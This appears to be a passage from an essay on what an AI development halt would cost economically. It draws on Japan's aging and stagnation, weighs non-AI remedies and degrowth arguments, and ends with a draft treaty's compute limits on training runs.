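Life expectancy rose by about five years between 1990 and 2024, to 81 for men and 87 for women. Unemployment peaked at a little over 5% in 2002 and was about 2.5% in 2024. More people had jobs in 2024 than in 1990, despite the smaller working-age population, because far more women worked and more people worked past 65. Recorded crimes fell from 2.85 million in 2002 to about 740,000 in 2024, and the murder rate is among the lowest in the world.

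The slump did lead to deaths, though. Suicides jumped by a third in 1998, just after the bank failures, and stayed above 30,000 a year until 2011. They have since fallen to about 20,000.

Pay did much worse than output. After inflation, the average worker earned over a tenth less in 2024 than in the mid-1990s. Shorter hours account for much of the drop, and many of the women and older people who joined the workforce took low-paid part-time or temporary jobs. Companies also kept more of their income as profit, and imports became more expensive relative to exports. Household consumption per person still rose, partly because more members of each household were earning. Real wages fell again throughout 2025 but rose in each of the first nine months of 2026, and in September they were 2.2% higher than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Japan's real wages rise 2.2 pct in September* (2026).

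The decline in Japan's births is running about 15 years ahead of official projections. Xinhua's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025* gives a total of 671,236 babies, 45% fewer than in 1990, and a fertility rate of 1.14. In November 2026, CNA's *Japan records first rise in births in 11 years* reported an increase, though this is only one year's figure. The rise is more surprising because 2026 is a "fire horse" year, which superstition considers a bad time to have daughters. In the previous fire horse year, 1966, births dropped by a quarter.

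Aging has hit the countryside hardest. Young people leave for Tokyo and a few other cities, and the villages they leave behind lose their schools, bus routes and maternity wards. About 9 million homes in Japan, roughly one in seven, were empty in 2023. A panel of business leaders and academics warned in 2024 that 744 of the country's 1,729 municipalities could lose more than half their young women by 2050 and might eventually disappear. For people in those places, "decline" is a fair description, even though the national averages have held.

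Japan has also lost ground in research. Around 2000 it ranked fourth in the world for papers among the most cited tenth in their field, and by the early 2020s it ranked thirteenth. The government's science policy institute found no recovery in 2025, except in patents, where Japan was still strong, according to Keguan Riben (2026), a Chinese-language site about Japanese science. In business, 149 of the world's 500 largest companies by revenue were Japanese in 1995, and about 40 were in 2024. The exchange rate explains part of that fall, since the yen was very strong in 1995 and very weak in 2024. Japanese scientists and companies mostly kept producing about as much as before, while China and others produced far more. Japan lost influence as its share shrank, but it could still use what the others discovered.

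### Interest rates, staff shortages and immigration in 2026

Japan's long period of falling prices and near-zero interest rates is over. In October 2026 the Bank of Japan judged that underlying inflation had reached its 2% target and held its interest rate at 1.25%, a level last seen in 1995 (Dow Jones, *Bank of Japan Holds Fire While Signaling Rate Hikes Ahead*, 2026). The government's ten-year borrowing rate reached 3.055% in September, the highest in 30 years (Xinhua, *Japan's 10-year gov't bond yield hits highest level since Sept. 1996*, 2026).

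Inflation has helped Japan's public finances so far because it raised nominal GDP faster than interest raised the debt. The IMF expects debt of 203% of GDP in 2026, down 25 percentage points in four years, and 193% in 2031. It expects Japan's debt position to improve more than that of any other G7 country (Nagahama, 2026, *International Comparison of Fiscal Outlooks for G7 Countries*). But it expects the ratio to start rising again from 2035, as the government spends more on interest and care for the elderly.

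The interest bill is already growing. For the budget year that starts in April 2027, the finance ministry has requested 36.6 trillion yen to service the debt, 17% more than the year before. Of that, 16.6 trillion is interest, according to China's state broadcaster CCTV News (2026), and the rest repays old bonds. The interest equals about a fifth of current tax revenue and around 2.5% of GDP. That share of GDP is lower than what the United States pays on a much smaller debt, because Japan issued most of its bonds when interest rates were near zero, but this advantage is fading.

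Voters gave Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's party a landslide in February 2026 on plans for more spending and lower taxes. The economist Randall Jones (2026) warned that these plans might slow debt reduction. Ministries then requested a record 143 trillion yen for 2027, up from an initial budget of 122 trillion for 2026, according to Xinhua's *Japan's FY2027 budget requests hit record 915 bln USD* (2026). Some of the extra money would go to AI and semiconductors.

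Employers cannot find enough staff. The health ministry expects a shortage of about 570,000 care workers by 2040. The IMF's *Transcript* (2026) of a February press conference and the OECD's *Japan needs to boost productivity and labour supply to address demographic pressures* (2026) both recommend bringing in more foreign workers. Japan has already been doing so, and its foreign population rose from about 1.1 million in 1990 to nearly 3.8 million at the end of 2024, or 3% of the population. In 2025 a party with the slogan "Japanese First" made large gains in an upper house election, and Takaichi has since promised stricter rules, so Japan may find it harder to admit workers when it most needs them.

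### Italy and South Korea

Italy's economy did worse than Japan's even though its working-age population shrank much more slowly, by less than 0.1% a year between 1991 and 2019, compared with 0.54% in Japan. From 2008 to 2019, Italian output per working-age adult fell slightly and output per person fell by 0.36% a year, a small decline in living standards in a rich democracy at peace. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues think the causes go deeper than the financial crisis. Their model does not identify them, but the number of workers was not the main one. This suggests that a country's institutions and companies can matter more than its birth rate over a few decades, which is encouraging only if governments know how to improve them.

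South Korea will be a harder test than either. Its working-age population peaked more than 20 years after Japan's, but official projections show it falling by about 55% between 2022 and 2072, and nobody yet knows how a country copes with aging that fast. South Korea starts with far less public debt than Japan but also far less generous pensions, so nearly 40% of its older people already live in relative poverty.

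### One aging country in a growing world

Japan's record is good evidence against the claim that aging and slow growth must wreck a rich country within 30 years. It may even make aging look worse than it is, because Japan also had a banking crisis and a long deflation, which other aging countries might avoid. But Japan aged while most of the world was still growing, whereas many of the largest economies would age together during a long halt.

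The most important difference is that Japan could import new technology, while the world as a whole has nowhere to import it from. Japan produces only a small part of the world's new ideas and uses many from elsewhere, such as American software and foreign drugs. The number of researchers worldwide rose steeply throughout its "lost decades", so Japanese companies could keep adopting better methods even as the country's own research stood still. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues take technical progress as given, which is reasonable for one country but not for the whole world. In the earlier worked example, the number of researchers stops rising everywhere, which Japan has not experienced, and technology's growth drops from 1.3% a year to about 0.6% after 28 years.

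Japan's investments abroad also helped. By the end of 2024 its foreign assets exceeded its debts to foreigners by more than 80% of GDP. In 2025 it imported slightly more goods than it exported but still had a current-account surplus of 4.6% of GDP, according to the IMF, largely because of income from those investments. An aging country can live partly on the profits of younger economies, but the world as a whole cannot, because every foreign asset is another country's liability.

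Japan's government could borrow cheaply, and an aging world might share part of that advantage. Japan borrowed mainly from its own savers and banks, and the Bank of Japan came to own about half of all Japanese government bonds. The world as a whole also borrows only from itself, and slower growth would probably lower interest rates everywhere. But governments that now rely on foreign lenders would be competing for savings from the same aging countries, where pensioners would be spending theirs.

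The 30 years after 1990 were also easier for Japan than the next 30 are likely to be. Japan softened the loss of workers by drawing women and older people into jobs, but most of those who can work now do. Sicari, in the OECD's 2026 survey of Japan, cites a low-birth government scenario in which working-age people make up 49.9% of the population by 2050, compared with about 60% today. That would cut output per person by another sixth, about as much as aging did between 1991 and 2019. Official projections put the number of working-age people at about 45 million in 2070, roughly 40% below 2024. The decline economists have studied, up to 2019, was 14%.

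## Remedies for aging and slow growth that do not depend on AI

Most rich countries could still bring many more women and people in their sixties into work, as Japan has largely done already. Governments could also admit more immigrants, pay people to have children, encourage automation and get more out of their scientists, all without advanced AI. Extra workers would offset the effect of aging on output per person, but sustaining technological progress takes extra research, which is harder to get than extra workers.

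### Later retirement and more women in work

Bassanini, Farchy and colleagues (2025) estimated for the OECD how much aging will slow growth in its member countries. Output per person there grew by 1.0% a year between 2006 and 2019. About 0.7 points of that came from rising output per worker, and 0.3 from a growing share of people with jobs. They project that this share will shrink between 2024 and 2060, which would take about 0.1 points a year off growth. If output per worker keeps growing at the same rate, output per person would grow by 0.6% a year, and by 2060 it would be 14% lower than if the earlier pace had continued. Most of the slowdown comes from losing the boost from a rising share of people with jobs, and that rise could not have gone on forever.

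| Change by 2060 | Gain in yearly growth of output per person |
|---|---|
| Women are as likely to have jobs as men | 0.2 points |
| Working women put in as many hours as men | 0.16 points |
| Older people stay in work as long as in the best tenth of OECD countries | about 0.2 points |

These gains are close to the most that such measures could achieve. To match men, women of working age would have to raise their employment rate from 67% to almost 82%, and someone else would have to do much of the child care and housework they now do unpaid. Bassanini and colleagues therefore also considered a package achieving two-thirds of the possible gains from women's employment, later retirement and higher immigration. It would recover 70% of the lost growth, bringing growth back to 0.9% a year.

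Older people are already working more. According to the IMF's *The Longevity Dividend* (2025), workers over 50 accounted for 90% of the growth in European employment over the past decade. Later retirement also helps public budgets, because people who keep working pay contributions and do not yet draw a pension. In France, Italy and Spain, later retirement could offset the whole loss from aging, but France and Italy would have to raise employment among people aged 60 to 64 by at least 20 percentage points. This has proved politically difficult in France. The government raised the retirement age from 62 to 64 in 2023 despite months of strikes, but parliament suspended the increase at the end of 2025.

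The countries aging fastest have the least to gain. In Japan and South Korea, more than a fifth of people over 65 already work, so later retirement would add less than 0.05 percentage points to growth. South Korea is the only OECD country where the share of people with jobs would fall even if every part of the package fully succeeded.

All of these estimates also assume that output per worker keeps growing at its recent pace, which later retirement cannot ensure. Later retirement raises output as more people join the workforce, but once everyone who can work does, growth depends on technology again.

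### Migration

Immigrants are mostly of working age, so they can raise the share of people with jobs soon after they arrive. Bassanini and colleagues calculated that the median OECD country's output per person would grow 0.13 percentage points faster with net immigration of 0.61% of the population a year than with no migration. Only a quarter of OECD countries exceeded that rate between 2021 and 2024. The effect is small partly because immigrants in many countries are less likely to have jobs than people born there, at least at first, and because immigrants also grow old.

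If every OECD country did this, together they would need more than 8 million immigrants a year. Many could come from Africa for decades, since its workforce is still growing. Voter opposition in the receiving countries limits immigration more than the number of willing migrants does.

As long as some countries are young and poor, migration can raise world output, because a worker who moves to a rich country usually produces far more there. The increase may be even larger for scientists. Ruchir Agarwal and colleagues followed the careers of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and estimated that paying for talented foreigners to study in the United States could raise the scientific output of future generations worldwide by 42%.

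Once fertility is low everywhere, migration can only move a shrinking number of workers from one aging country to another. This is a serious problem for a permanent halt but matters less in a 50-year halt, because many of the Africans who would be working in the 2070s will be born before 2050, while African fertility is probably still above replacement.

### Paying people to have children

Countries that spend more on families have often had higher birth rates. In 2019, France, the Scandinavian countries and Hungary spent about 3% of GDP on family benefits, while Italy, Spain, Japan and South Korea spent about 1.5% and had lower birth rates, Asia Times reported. OECD countries spent an average of 2% in 2023, according to the OECD's *Family and child benefits*.

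But high spending has not kept birth rates up. France's fertility rate fell from 2.0 in 2014 to about 1.6 in 2024, though demographers generally credit French family policy with an extra 0.1 to 0.2 children per woman. Nordic parents have long had generous paid leave, but The Fuller Project reports recent rates of 1.3 in Finland, 1.4 in Sweden and Norway, and 1.5 in Denmark. South Korea has spent roughly $270 billion on trying to raise births and still has one of the lowest rates in the world.

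Hungary looked like an exception until its fertility rate fell again. Under Viktor Orbán it introduced large tax breaks and loans for parents, and the rate rose from 1.23 in 2011 to 1.61 in 2021. By 2024 it was back down to 1.38, according to the Warsaw think tank OSW. The Czech rate rose and fell by similar amounts over the same years without a comparable campaign, so policy may explain only part of Hungary's rise. Some couples may also have had children earlier rather than having more of them. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* finds that such policies can change the annual rate a lot while hardly changing how many children women have over their lives.

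Estimates of the cost per additional birth vary widely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fertility Rate Roundup #1*, put it at about $17,000 for Australia's baby bonus. He divided a $1,000 increase in the payment by the 6% rise in births that followed, which assumes the larger payment caused the whole rise. Robert Drago and colleagues, who tried to separate the bonus from other influences, estimated at least 126,000 Australian dollars.

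AEI's *Hungary's Fertility Outcomes Highlight Pro-Natal Policy Limitations* cites an estimate that an extra $250 billion a year would raise fertility by 0.2 children per woman. In the United States that would mean about 450,000 more births a year, at a cost of over $500,000 per additional birth. The cost per birth is so high because a government cannot pay only the parents who would not otherwise have had another child, so most of the money goes to families who would have had the child anyway. The money still benefits those families, and the total is under 1% of American GDP, which a government that badly wanted more children could afford.

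But the children would arrive too late to help much. In the simplified country described earlier, where fertility has long been 1.4 and nobody migrates, the workforce shrinks as follows.

| Fertility from the first day of the halt | Workforce after 20 years | Workforce after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1.4 | −24% | −49% |
| Rises to 1.6 | −24% | −45% |
| Rises to 2.1 | −24% | −34% |

Even an immediate return to replacement fertility, which no one knows how to bring about, would prevent less than a third of the 50-year loss. Workers would have more dependants until the extra children grew up. Bassanini and colleagues estimate that if fertility climbed back to replacement by 2035, output per person in 2060 would be about the same as without the recovery.

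In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso say they want world population to level off rather than shrink with each generation, mainly because more people make more discoveries. As Reason notes in its review, they know of no policy that has ever brought a country's fertility back to replacement. They also doubt that force works, because fertility in China fell during the one-child policy at about the same rate as in similar countries without such a policy.

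Spears and Geruso propose no policies of their own, according to the University of Texas magazine Life & Letters (2025). They think men should do more of the parenting and housework, so that women do not have to sacrifice their careers to sustain a larger population. Washington Monthly objects that hoping for this will not make men do it. The book's pessimism about quick remedies is most useful to critics of a permanent halt. In projections by Spears and colleagues, the size at which world population stabilizes depends on when fertility starts to recover, so a late recovery leaves fewer people in every later generation.

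### Robots in aging countries

When workers become scarce, their wages rise and machines become a better investment. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) tests whether aging has this effect, using data on industrial robots in 60 countries from 1993 to 2014. It measures aging by the number of people aged 56 and over per 100 people aged 21 to 55, because the younger group does most of the manual work in factories.

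A rise of 20 in that ratio between 1990 and 2025 was associated with about three more robots per thousand industrial workers by 2014, a large effect given that the average country had only 3.5. This effect accounts for about half of the gap in robot adoption between Germany, which is aging quickly, and the United States.

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether robots might instead cause aging, for example because countries with many robots attract fewer young immigrants. They used only the part of each country's aging that followed from its birth rates between 1950 and 1985, and their estimate of aging's effect on robot adoption hardly changed. Aging did not make countries adopt more computers or hand-operated machines, which suggests that firms used robots specifically to replace missing manual workers. Aging countries also patented and exported more automation technology, so other countries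 could buy it from them.

It is less clear how much automation offsets aging. Acemoglu and Restrepo noted in a 2018 draft that aging could raise or lower productivity in their model, even after firms respond with machines. In a separate US study, they estimated that each robot replaced about 3.3 workers. At that rate, three robots per thousand industrial workers do the jobs of 1% of the industrial workforce, while the aging that led firms to install them cuts the younger group's share of adults by about ten percentage points. Robots have spread widely since, and by 2023 South Korea had one for every ten manufacturing workers. But aging countries are mostly short of nurses and carers, and the study found its effect only in industry.

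Acemoglu (2026) is still fairly hopeful. In *The Silver Linings Of an Aging World*, published that November, he argues that aging countries should invest in technology and adapt their institutions to longer lives. They will have little time to do so. By 2035, he notes, China will have almost 34 older people for every 100 of working age, up from 21 today.

### More research from the same population

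Governments could fund much more research. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that a dollar spent on innovation returns at least four dollars to society, even on cautious assumptions. That is an average, and additional spending may return less, but it would still be worthwhile unless its return were far lower.

Scientists could also spend more of their time on science. In a 2018 survey, American researchers with federal grants said administrative work took 44% of their research time. Halving that work would give them nearly 40% more time for actual research. Company researchers fill in fewer grant forms, so the gain across all research would be smaller.

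How funders choose projects matters too. Most American medical research depends on grants that last a few years and pay for projects scientists describe in advance. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives its scientists longer funding and lets them change direction. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues compared the institute's scientists with others who had won similar early prizes but had ordinary grants, and estimated that the institute's funding nearly doubled the number of papers among the most cited 1%. It is unclear whether this would work for average scientists, because the institute chooses people who are likely to use the freedom well.

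The largest reserve of potential researchers is talented people who never enter research. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked American patents to tax and school records. They calculated that the country would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from rich families. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé found that among teenagers who did equally well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, those from poor countries went on to publish about a third fewer papers than those from rich ones. But much of the gap opens in childhood, and a child who gets better schooling in 2030 will not be running experiments before about 2050.

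Housing and permitting reforms would work faster, because they help people who are already trained. High rents keep workers and scientists out of the cities where they would be most productive. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti estimated in 2019 that limits on housing cut American growth between 1964 and 2009 by more than a third, but another economist later found errors in their model, so the estimate is unreliable. Permits slow the use of new technology more than its invention. Between 2010 and 2018, American agencies took an average of four and a half years to complete a full environmental review of a large project such as a highway or a power line.

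Such reforms would do the most good if Fort and her co-authors are right that a shortage of ideas is not holding back growth. But a country can remove a bad rule only once. If reform raised output by 10% over 20 years, it would add about half a percentage point to annual growth in that period and nothing afterwards.

### Longer careers and enhanced abilities

Healthier aging would make later retirement easier. IMF researchers found in 2025 that people aged 70 in 2022 did as well on cognitive tests as people aged 53 had in 2000. If scientists who now work from 28 to 65 worked until 70, there would eventually be 14% more working scientists. Drugs that slowed aging itself could do much more, but nobody has yet shown that one works in people.

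Scott Alexander's preferred alternative to AI was genetic enhancement, which now means choosing among embryos. Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated in 2019 that if couples picked the embryo with the best genetic score, their children would gain about 2.5 IQ points on average. If every couple did this, the number of children scoring above 130 would rise by nearly half. But only a few per cent of babies in rich countries come from IVF, and for most other couples the procedure would be expensive and unpleasant. Better genetic predictors would increase the gain, and so would editing embryos if it became safe.

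Alexander thought governments were more likely to ban enhancement than AI, and current law supports his view. About 70 countries already forbid pregnancies with edited embryos, and Britain does not let parents select embryos for intelligence. A ban on enhancement would be easier to evade than a ban on training large AI models, because parents can travel to a clinic abroad and American companies already sell intelligence scores for embryos. But it would still keep enhancement too rare to add many researchers.

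An enhanced child born in 2030 would begin research in the mid-2050s. Enhancement would therefore come too late to help during a 20-year halt, but could help for about two decades of a 50-year one.

### What the remedies add up to

Over 20 years, the OECD's slowdown would cost rich countries about 8% of output per person. A programme that recovered 70% of the lost growth would reduce the loss to about 2%.

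Suppose funding reform makes every researcher 25% more productive, which is an assumption rather than an estimate, and the number of researchers triples over 50 years. In the research model used earlier, without counting any help from narrow AI or existing AI models, technology would grow as follows.

| Research during the halt | Technology after 20 years | Technology after 50 years | Yearly growth by year 50 |
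|---|---|---|---|
| Constant number, no reform | +21% | +43% | 0.4% |
| Constant number, 25% more productive | +25% | +50% | 0.5% |
| Number triples, 25% more productive | +30% | +74% | 0.9% |
| Steady growth | +30% | +92% | 1.3% |

With both changes, technology would be as advanced after 20 years as under steady growth. The number of researchers would have to rise by 2.2% a year. It rose faster than that between 2014 and 2018, when UNESCO counted a 13.7% increase worldwide, or more than 3% a year. The new recruits might be less able than the existing researchers. Even so, a 20-year halt need not bring stagnation if governments start early and carry out most of these reforms.

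After 50 years, technology would be 9% behind where steady growth would have taken it if both changes were made, and 25% behind if neither were. Keeping the gap to 9% depends on recruiting ever more scientists while workforces in many countries shrink. Under 2% of South Korea's workers are researchers, already one of the highest shares in the world. If the country tripled their number while its workforce fell by 55%, more than a tenth of its workers would be doing research, and it would also need far more people to care for the elderly. Most of the additional researchers would therefore have to come from India and Africa, and many would have to start school in the first half of the halt.

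## Whether a society needs economic growth: steady-state and degrowth replies

Even with generous reforms, growth would probably be slow by the end of a 50-year halt. Some economists would not mind, because they deny that stagnation seriously harms an already rich society. Most of them wanted to protect the environment or to free people from the pursuit of wealth, and were not thinking about AI.

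### Mill's stationary state and Daly's steady state

Economists before John Stuart Mill dreaded the end of growth. Adam Smith assumed that most people would live in hardship wherever wealth stopped increasing, since a growing population would have to share it. Mill answered in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that this hardship would follow only if people kept having large families. If they had fewer children, and the law limited how much anyone could inherit, workers in a country with constant wealth could be well paid and have plenty of leisure. He thought this would be "a very considerable improvement on our present condition."

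Mill made exceptions for poor countries, which still needed to produce more, and for national defence, since a country that fell far behind its neighbours might lose its independence. He also expected people to keep inventing things, but to use their inventions to shorten the working day instead of adding to output.

Herman Daly, an economist who once worked at the World Bank, turned Mill's idea into an environmental programme. *A Steady-State Economy* (Daly, 2008) describes a constant population with a constant stock of buildings, machines and goods. People would maintain that stock by using materials and energy no faster than nature could replenish the resources and absorb the waste. Quality could still improve. If cars lasted twenty years instead of ten, for example, a country could keep 1,000 on the road by building 50 a year instead of 100.

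Mill and Daly both worried about overpopulation, but many countries would begin an AI halt with too few births to keep their populations steady. In *From a Failed-Growth Economy to a Steady-State Economy*, Daly (2010) rules out continuous shrinking as well as continuous growth. His steady state would therefore need about 2.1 children per woman in the long run, and a country that stayed at 1.4 would not qualify.

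### Degrowth and the environment

Supporters of degrowth go further and want rich countries to plan a cut in production. Kallis, Hickel and colleagues (2025) make the case in *Post-growth*, a paper in *The Lancet Planetary Health* whose title is their umbrella term for degrowth, steady-state economics and related views. They would cut the most damaging and least necessary production and expand useful services such as health care. They expect GDP to fall as a result, but that is not their goal.

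Their environmental argument starts from the claim that humanity has crossed six of nine "planetary boundaries", limits that scientists have proposed for pressures such as carbon emissions and species loss. Growth makes it harder to get back within those limits because material use has tended to rise with output. Many economies now use less material per dollar of output, but Kallis and colleagues found no evidence that any had kept growing while steadily reducing its total material use.

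The link between growth and carbon emissions is weaker. Several rich countries cut emissions while growing between 2005 and 2015, even counting emissions from making the goods they imported. But many of them were growing slowly, and the cuts were too small. By one estimate of countries' fair shares, Britain would have to cut emissions by 10% a year and Sweden by 12%, about twice what they have promised. Kallis and colleagues accept that an economy could in theory grow within environmental limits, but they think it would be reckless to count on it.

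This argument gives limited support to a halt, because a halt would slow growth by slowing technology, and better technology also makes production cleaner. Suppose output grows by 2% a year while emissions per unit of output fall by 4%, so that total emissions fall by about 2%. If a halt cut both rates by 1.5 percentage points, emissions would still fall by about 2% a year, and people would be poorer than they would have been without it.

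### Income and happiness

Post-growth economists also argue that growth adds little to well-being once a country is rich. People get used to higher incomes, compare themselves with others who are also getting richer, and compete for things that only a few can have, such as a house in the best neighbourhood. In the 1970s Richard Easterlin observed that richer people and richer countries are happier at any given time, but that people do not become happier as their country's economy grows. Economists still dispute this, and according to Kallis and colleagues the answer depends on the countries, the period and the measure of well-being.

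Surveys suggest that most people's happiness keeps rising with income, even at high incomes. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off, as Penn Today recounts. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising well beyond that. Kahneman and Killingsworth then investigated together why their results differed, and found that happiness stopped rising at about $100,000 among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. Among everyone else it kept rising, and a 10% increase in income went with the same gain in happiness however much people already earned, Killingsworth explained in Nautilus' *Does more money make us happier?* He later found that millionaires were happier than people earning over $500,000 a year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher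 finds* (2024).

If the same percentage rise in income is worth the same to everyone, an extra dollar matters less to a rich person, but a year of 1.5% growth matters as much to a rich country as to a poor one. This is a problem for the view that rich countries have grown enough. But Killingsworth compared people who had different incomes at the same time. Some of them may be happier because they are richer than others, and growth cannot make everyone richer than everyone else, so Easterlin and Killingsworth could both be right.

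A halt would slow income growth for nearly everyone, so people would have less reason to feel they were falling behind their neighbours. They might still mind becoming poorer than they used to be. Kallis and colleagues cite evidence that happiness drops when GDP shrinks, even though it does not reliably rise when GDP grows. If that is right, decades of stagnation would reduce happiness only a little, but decline would reduce it a lot. A serious limitation of happiness surveys, however, is that they leave out people who have died of diseases that better medicine could have cured.

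### How much production a decent life takes

In *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?*, Hickel and Sullivan (2024) work out how much growth the world needs from a list of what each person needs. The list includes a 60-square-metre home for a family of four, enough food, a fridge-freezer, 50 litres of water per person a day, a phone for everyone over ten, a laptop per household, schools, hospitals and transport. More than 80% of people now lack at least one of the things on such lists. Hickel and Sullivan think it is wrong to calculate the growth needed by raising every poorer country to Denmark's average income, which would take at least four times today's world output, because rich countries produce a great deal that does little for well-being.

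Hickel and Sullivan assume a world population of 8.5 billion in 2050. The UN expects about 9.6 billion, so the last column adjusts their figures.

| Needed for decent living, as a share of current world use | 8.5 billion people | 9.6 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, with the most efficient technology available | 30% | 34% |
| Energy, with good technology already in wide use | 44% | 49% |
| Materials, with large changes in diet, housing and transport | 29% | 33% |
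| Materials, with smaller changes | 42% | 48% |

Even the least favourable figure leaves about half of today's energy and materials for other purposes, including science. Hickel and Sullivan stress that their list is a minimum, not a target.

Hospitals and schools need nurses and teachers as well as energy and materials, and aging countries are already short of staff. The lowest figure for materials also assumes vegetarian diets and a shift of more than half of car travel to public transport, changes that many voters would resist. Having enough resources in total doesn't ensure that they reach the people who need them. *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?* estimates that the world uses about 2.5 times the energy and materials that decent living for all would require, but half of countries still fall short.

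Mill, Daly and Hickel all accept that poor countries need to produce more. Kallis and colleagues report that countries typically meet basic goals for health, schooling, water and energy at a GDP of around $15,000 per person, in 2011 prices. A country at half that level could reach it in 14 years by growing at 5% a year, using technology that already exists. A halt need not keep poor countries poor, although advanced AI might have helped them sooner, for instance by giving medical advice where there are few doctors. A planned cut in rich countries' consumption could hurt poor countries more directly, because many depend on exports to rich ones. Kallis and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say that policies to deal with it are underdeveloped.

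### Jobs, pensions and debts without growth

Post-growth economists largely agree with critics of a halt that stagnation is dangerous under the institutions rich countries have now. Kallis and colleagues write that "stagnation under capitalism poses substantial risks to institutional stability." They want to rebuild those institutions to no longer depend on growth.

Their best evidence that this could work comes from computer models of whole economies. LowGrow SFC simulates Canada to 2065, and Eurogreen France to 2050. In both, governments tax carbon, shorten working hours and redistribute income. Growth slows or output falls, but employment holds up, inequality drops and emissions fall much further than they otherwise would. Public debt rises, though Kallis and colleagues judge it sustainable.

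In these models, shorter working hours do much to prevent unemployment. If output per hour rises by 1% a year while total output stays the same, employers need 1% fewer hours of work every year. They can either lay people off or let everyone work a little less. But in an aging country during a long halt, the workforce would be shrinking and output per hour would be rising only slowly, so shorter hours would make staff shortages worse.

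For pensions, Daly sees no alternative to higher taxes, later retirement or lower benefits, choices that aging countries face anyway. He says the system is "hardly in 'crisis'". Kallis and colleagues would add a wealth tax, and free or cheap public services so that people need less money to live on. Some post-growth economists would also have governments create money to pay for services and use taxes to hold down inflation. Kallis and colleagues list obvious difficulties, such as rich people moving their wealth abroad, and say that how to pay for social services without growth needs further research.

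Old debts are harder to repay when incomes stop growing. Daly expects interest rates to be low in a steady state and would welcome a smaller financial sector. In some models, an economy can pay interest without growing if households receive all the profits from the interest. But Kallis and colleagues cite a study of ten past economies with little or no growth, where interest-bearing loans caused trouble and the authorities sometimes cancelled debts or banned compound interest. Cancelling government debt today would wipe out part of the savings that pension funds hold in bonds.

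Degrowth research has drawn sharp criticism. Savin and van den Bergh's *Reviewing studies of degrowth* (2024) examined 561 publications with "degrowth" or "post-growth" in the title and classed almost 90% of them as opinion rather than analysis. Only 17 used a formal model. Many of the others relied on a few interviews or studied unusual places, such as two Greek islands with about 8,000 and 200 inhabitants.

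In *A response to Savin and van den Bergh*, Parrique (2024) objected that their review had left out much of the best work by searching only titles. One research project produced 33 papers, about half of them based on data or models, and only two would have qualified for the review. He also pointed out that Keynes's *General Theory* would count as opinion by the reviewers' standard.

Parrique is right that the 90% figure does not describe the whole field. The sample excluded even the study behind Eurogreen because of its title. But much of the work he defends measures resource use and human needs, which cannot show whether a modern economy would remain stable without growth. No country has deliberately tried to do without growth, and Kallis and colleagues say existing national models need to better account for trade and money moving across borders.

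### Choosing slow growth

Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston, thinks slow growth can be a sign of success. American output per person grew by 2.25% a year in the second half of the twentieth century but by only 1% a year in the first two decades of the twenty-first, according to Clancy's *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*. In *Slow economic growth is a sign of success* (2020), Vollrath attributes most of the slowdown to smaller families. The baby boomers were numerous and well educated, and they raised growth by about 1.25 percentage points as they entered work, a boost that disappeared as they began to retire. People had fewer children largely because women had better careers and better contraception, and few would want to reverse those changes.

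A smaller part of the slowdown, 0.2 to 0.25 percentage points, came from a shift in spending towards services. As factories became more productive, people could spend more of their money on health care, education and travel, where productivity is harder to raise. If a restaurant halves its staff, diners get worse service, whereas a factory can make the same laptop with half the workers.

If Vollrath is right, the American slowdown is weak evidence that ideas are running out. But Clancy notes in *The slowdown we wanted* that Vollrath is defending the causes of slow growth, and that slow growth is not good in itself. A slowdown brought on by an AI halt would have a different cause. By Vollrath's reasoning, the halt would be a success only if its safety benefits outweighed the lost growth.

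Someone can defend a halt without believing that growth is bad. Van den Bergh favours "agrowth", which means ignoring GDP and judging policies by their other effects. He and Savin report that both the public and experts prefer this to degrowth. Kallis and colleagues cite economic research in which the best rate of consumption growth falls close to zero once people account for the dangers of new technology and their own wish for safety. Someone who accepts that argument could still oppose a halt if they thought the danger from AI was small.

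Savin and van den Bergh complain that many authors treat unplanned slow growth as degrowth, citing Japan's stagnation, Cuba after the Soviet collapse or Greece after 2008. Daly similarly distinguishes a growth economy that stops growing from an economy designed not to grow. He compares the first to an aeroplane, which crashes if it stops moving forward, and the second to a helicopter, which can hover. A halt on its own would be closer to the stalled aeroplane, since controls on AI chips do not reform pensions or working hours. Japan is therefore fairly good evidence about a halt, even though it is poor evidence about degrowth. Governments would have decades to make reforms, but the draft treaty does not require them to.

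Mill argued that knowledge can grow when output does not, which is his most useful point for a defender of a halt. In the earlier example with a constant number of researchers, technology improves by 43% over 50 years. If people took all of that gain as leisure, a 40-hour week would shrink to 28 hours with no loss of output. Economists would record complete stagnation, although nobody would be worse off. Daly also wants fewer and shorter patents so that knowledge spreads freely, though governments might then have to pay for research that companies no longer found profitable.

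Mill and Daly wanted to limit production while knowledge kept growing, but a halt would restrict a source of new knowledge without restricting how much people produce. Their proposals could spread existing medicines more fairly, but a patient with Alzheimer's disease needs a treatment that nobody has yet discovered.

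## What limits on computing power would cost science and the digital economy

Researchers looking for such treatments increasingly use AI, and a halt would restrict their chips as well as their models. The draft treaty caps computing power because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, and they call their numbers for the cap best guesses. Any cap on computing power would also restrict some work that has little to do with superintelligence.

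### The limits in the draft

The draft counts the arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model.

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, unless the coalition's technical body makes an exception |

In the middle band, a laboratory would have to submit its code and give inspectors access to its training data. Both American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present and approve the run in writing. The laboratory could use only methods on an approved list. For models that already exist, the ban on further training would start lower, at 10^23 operations.

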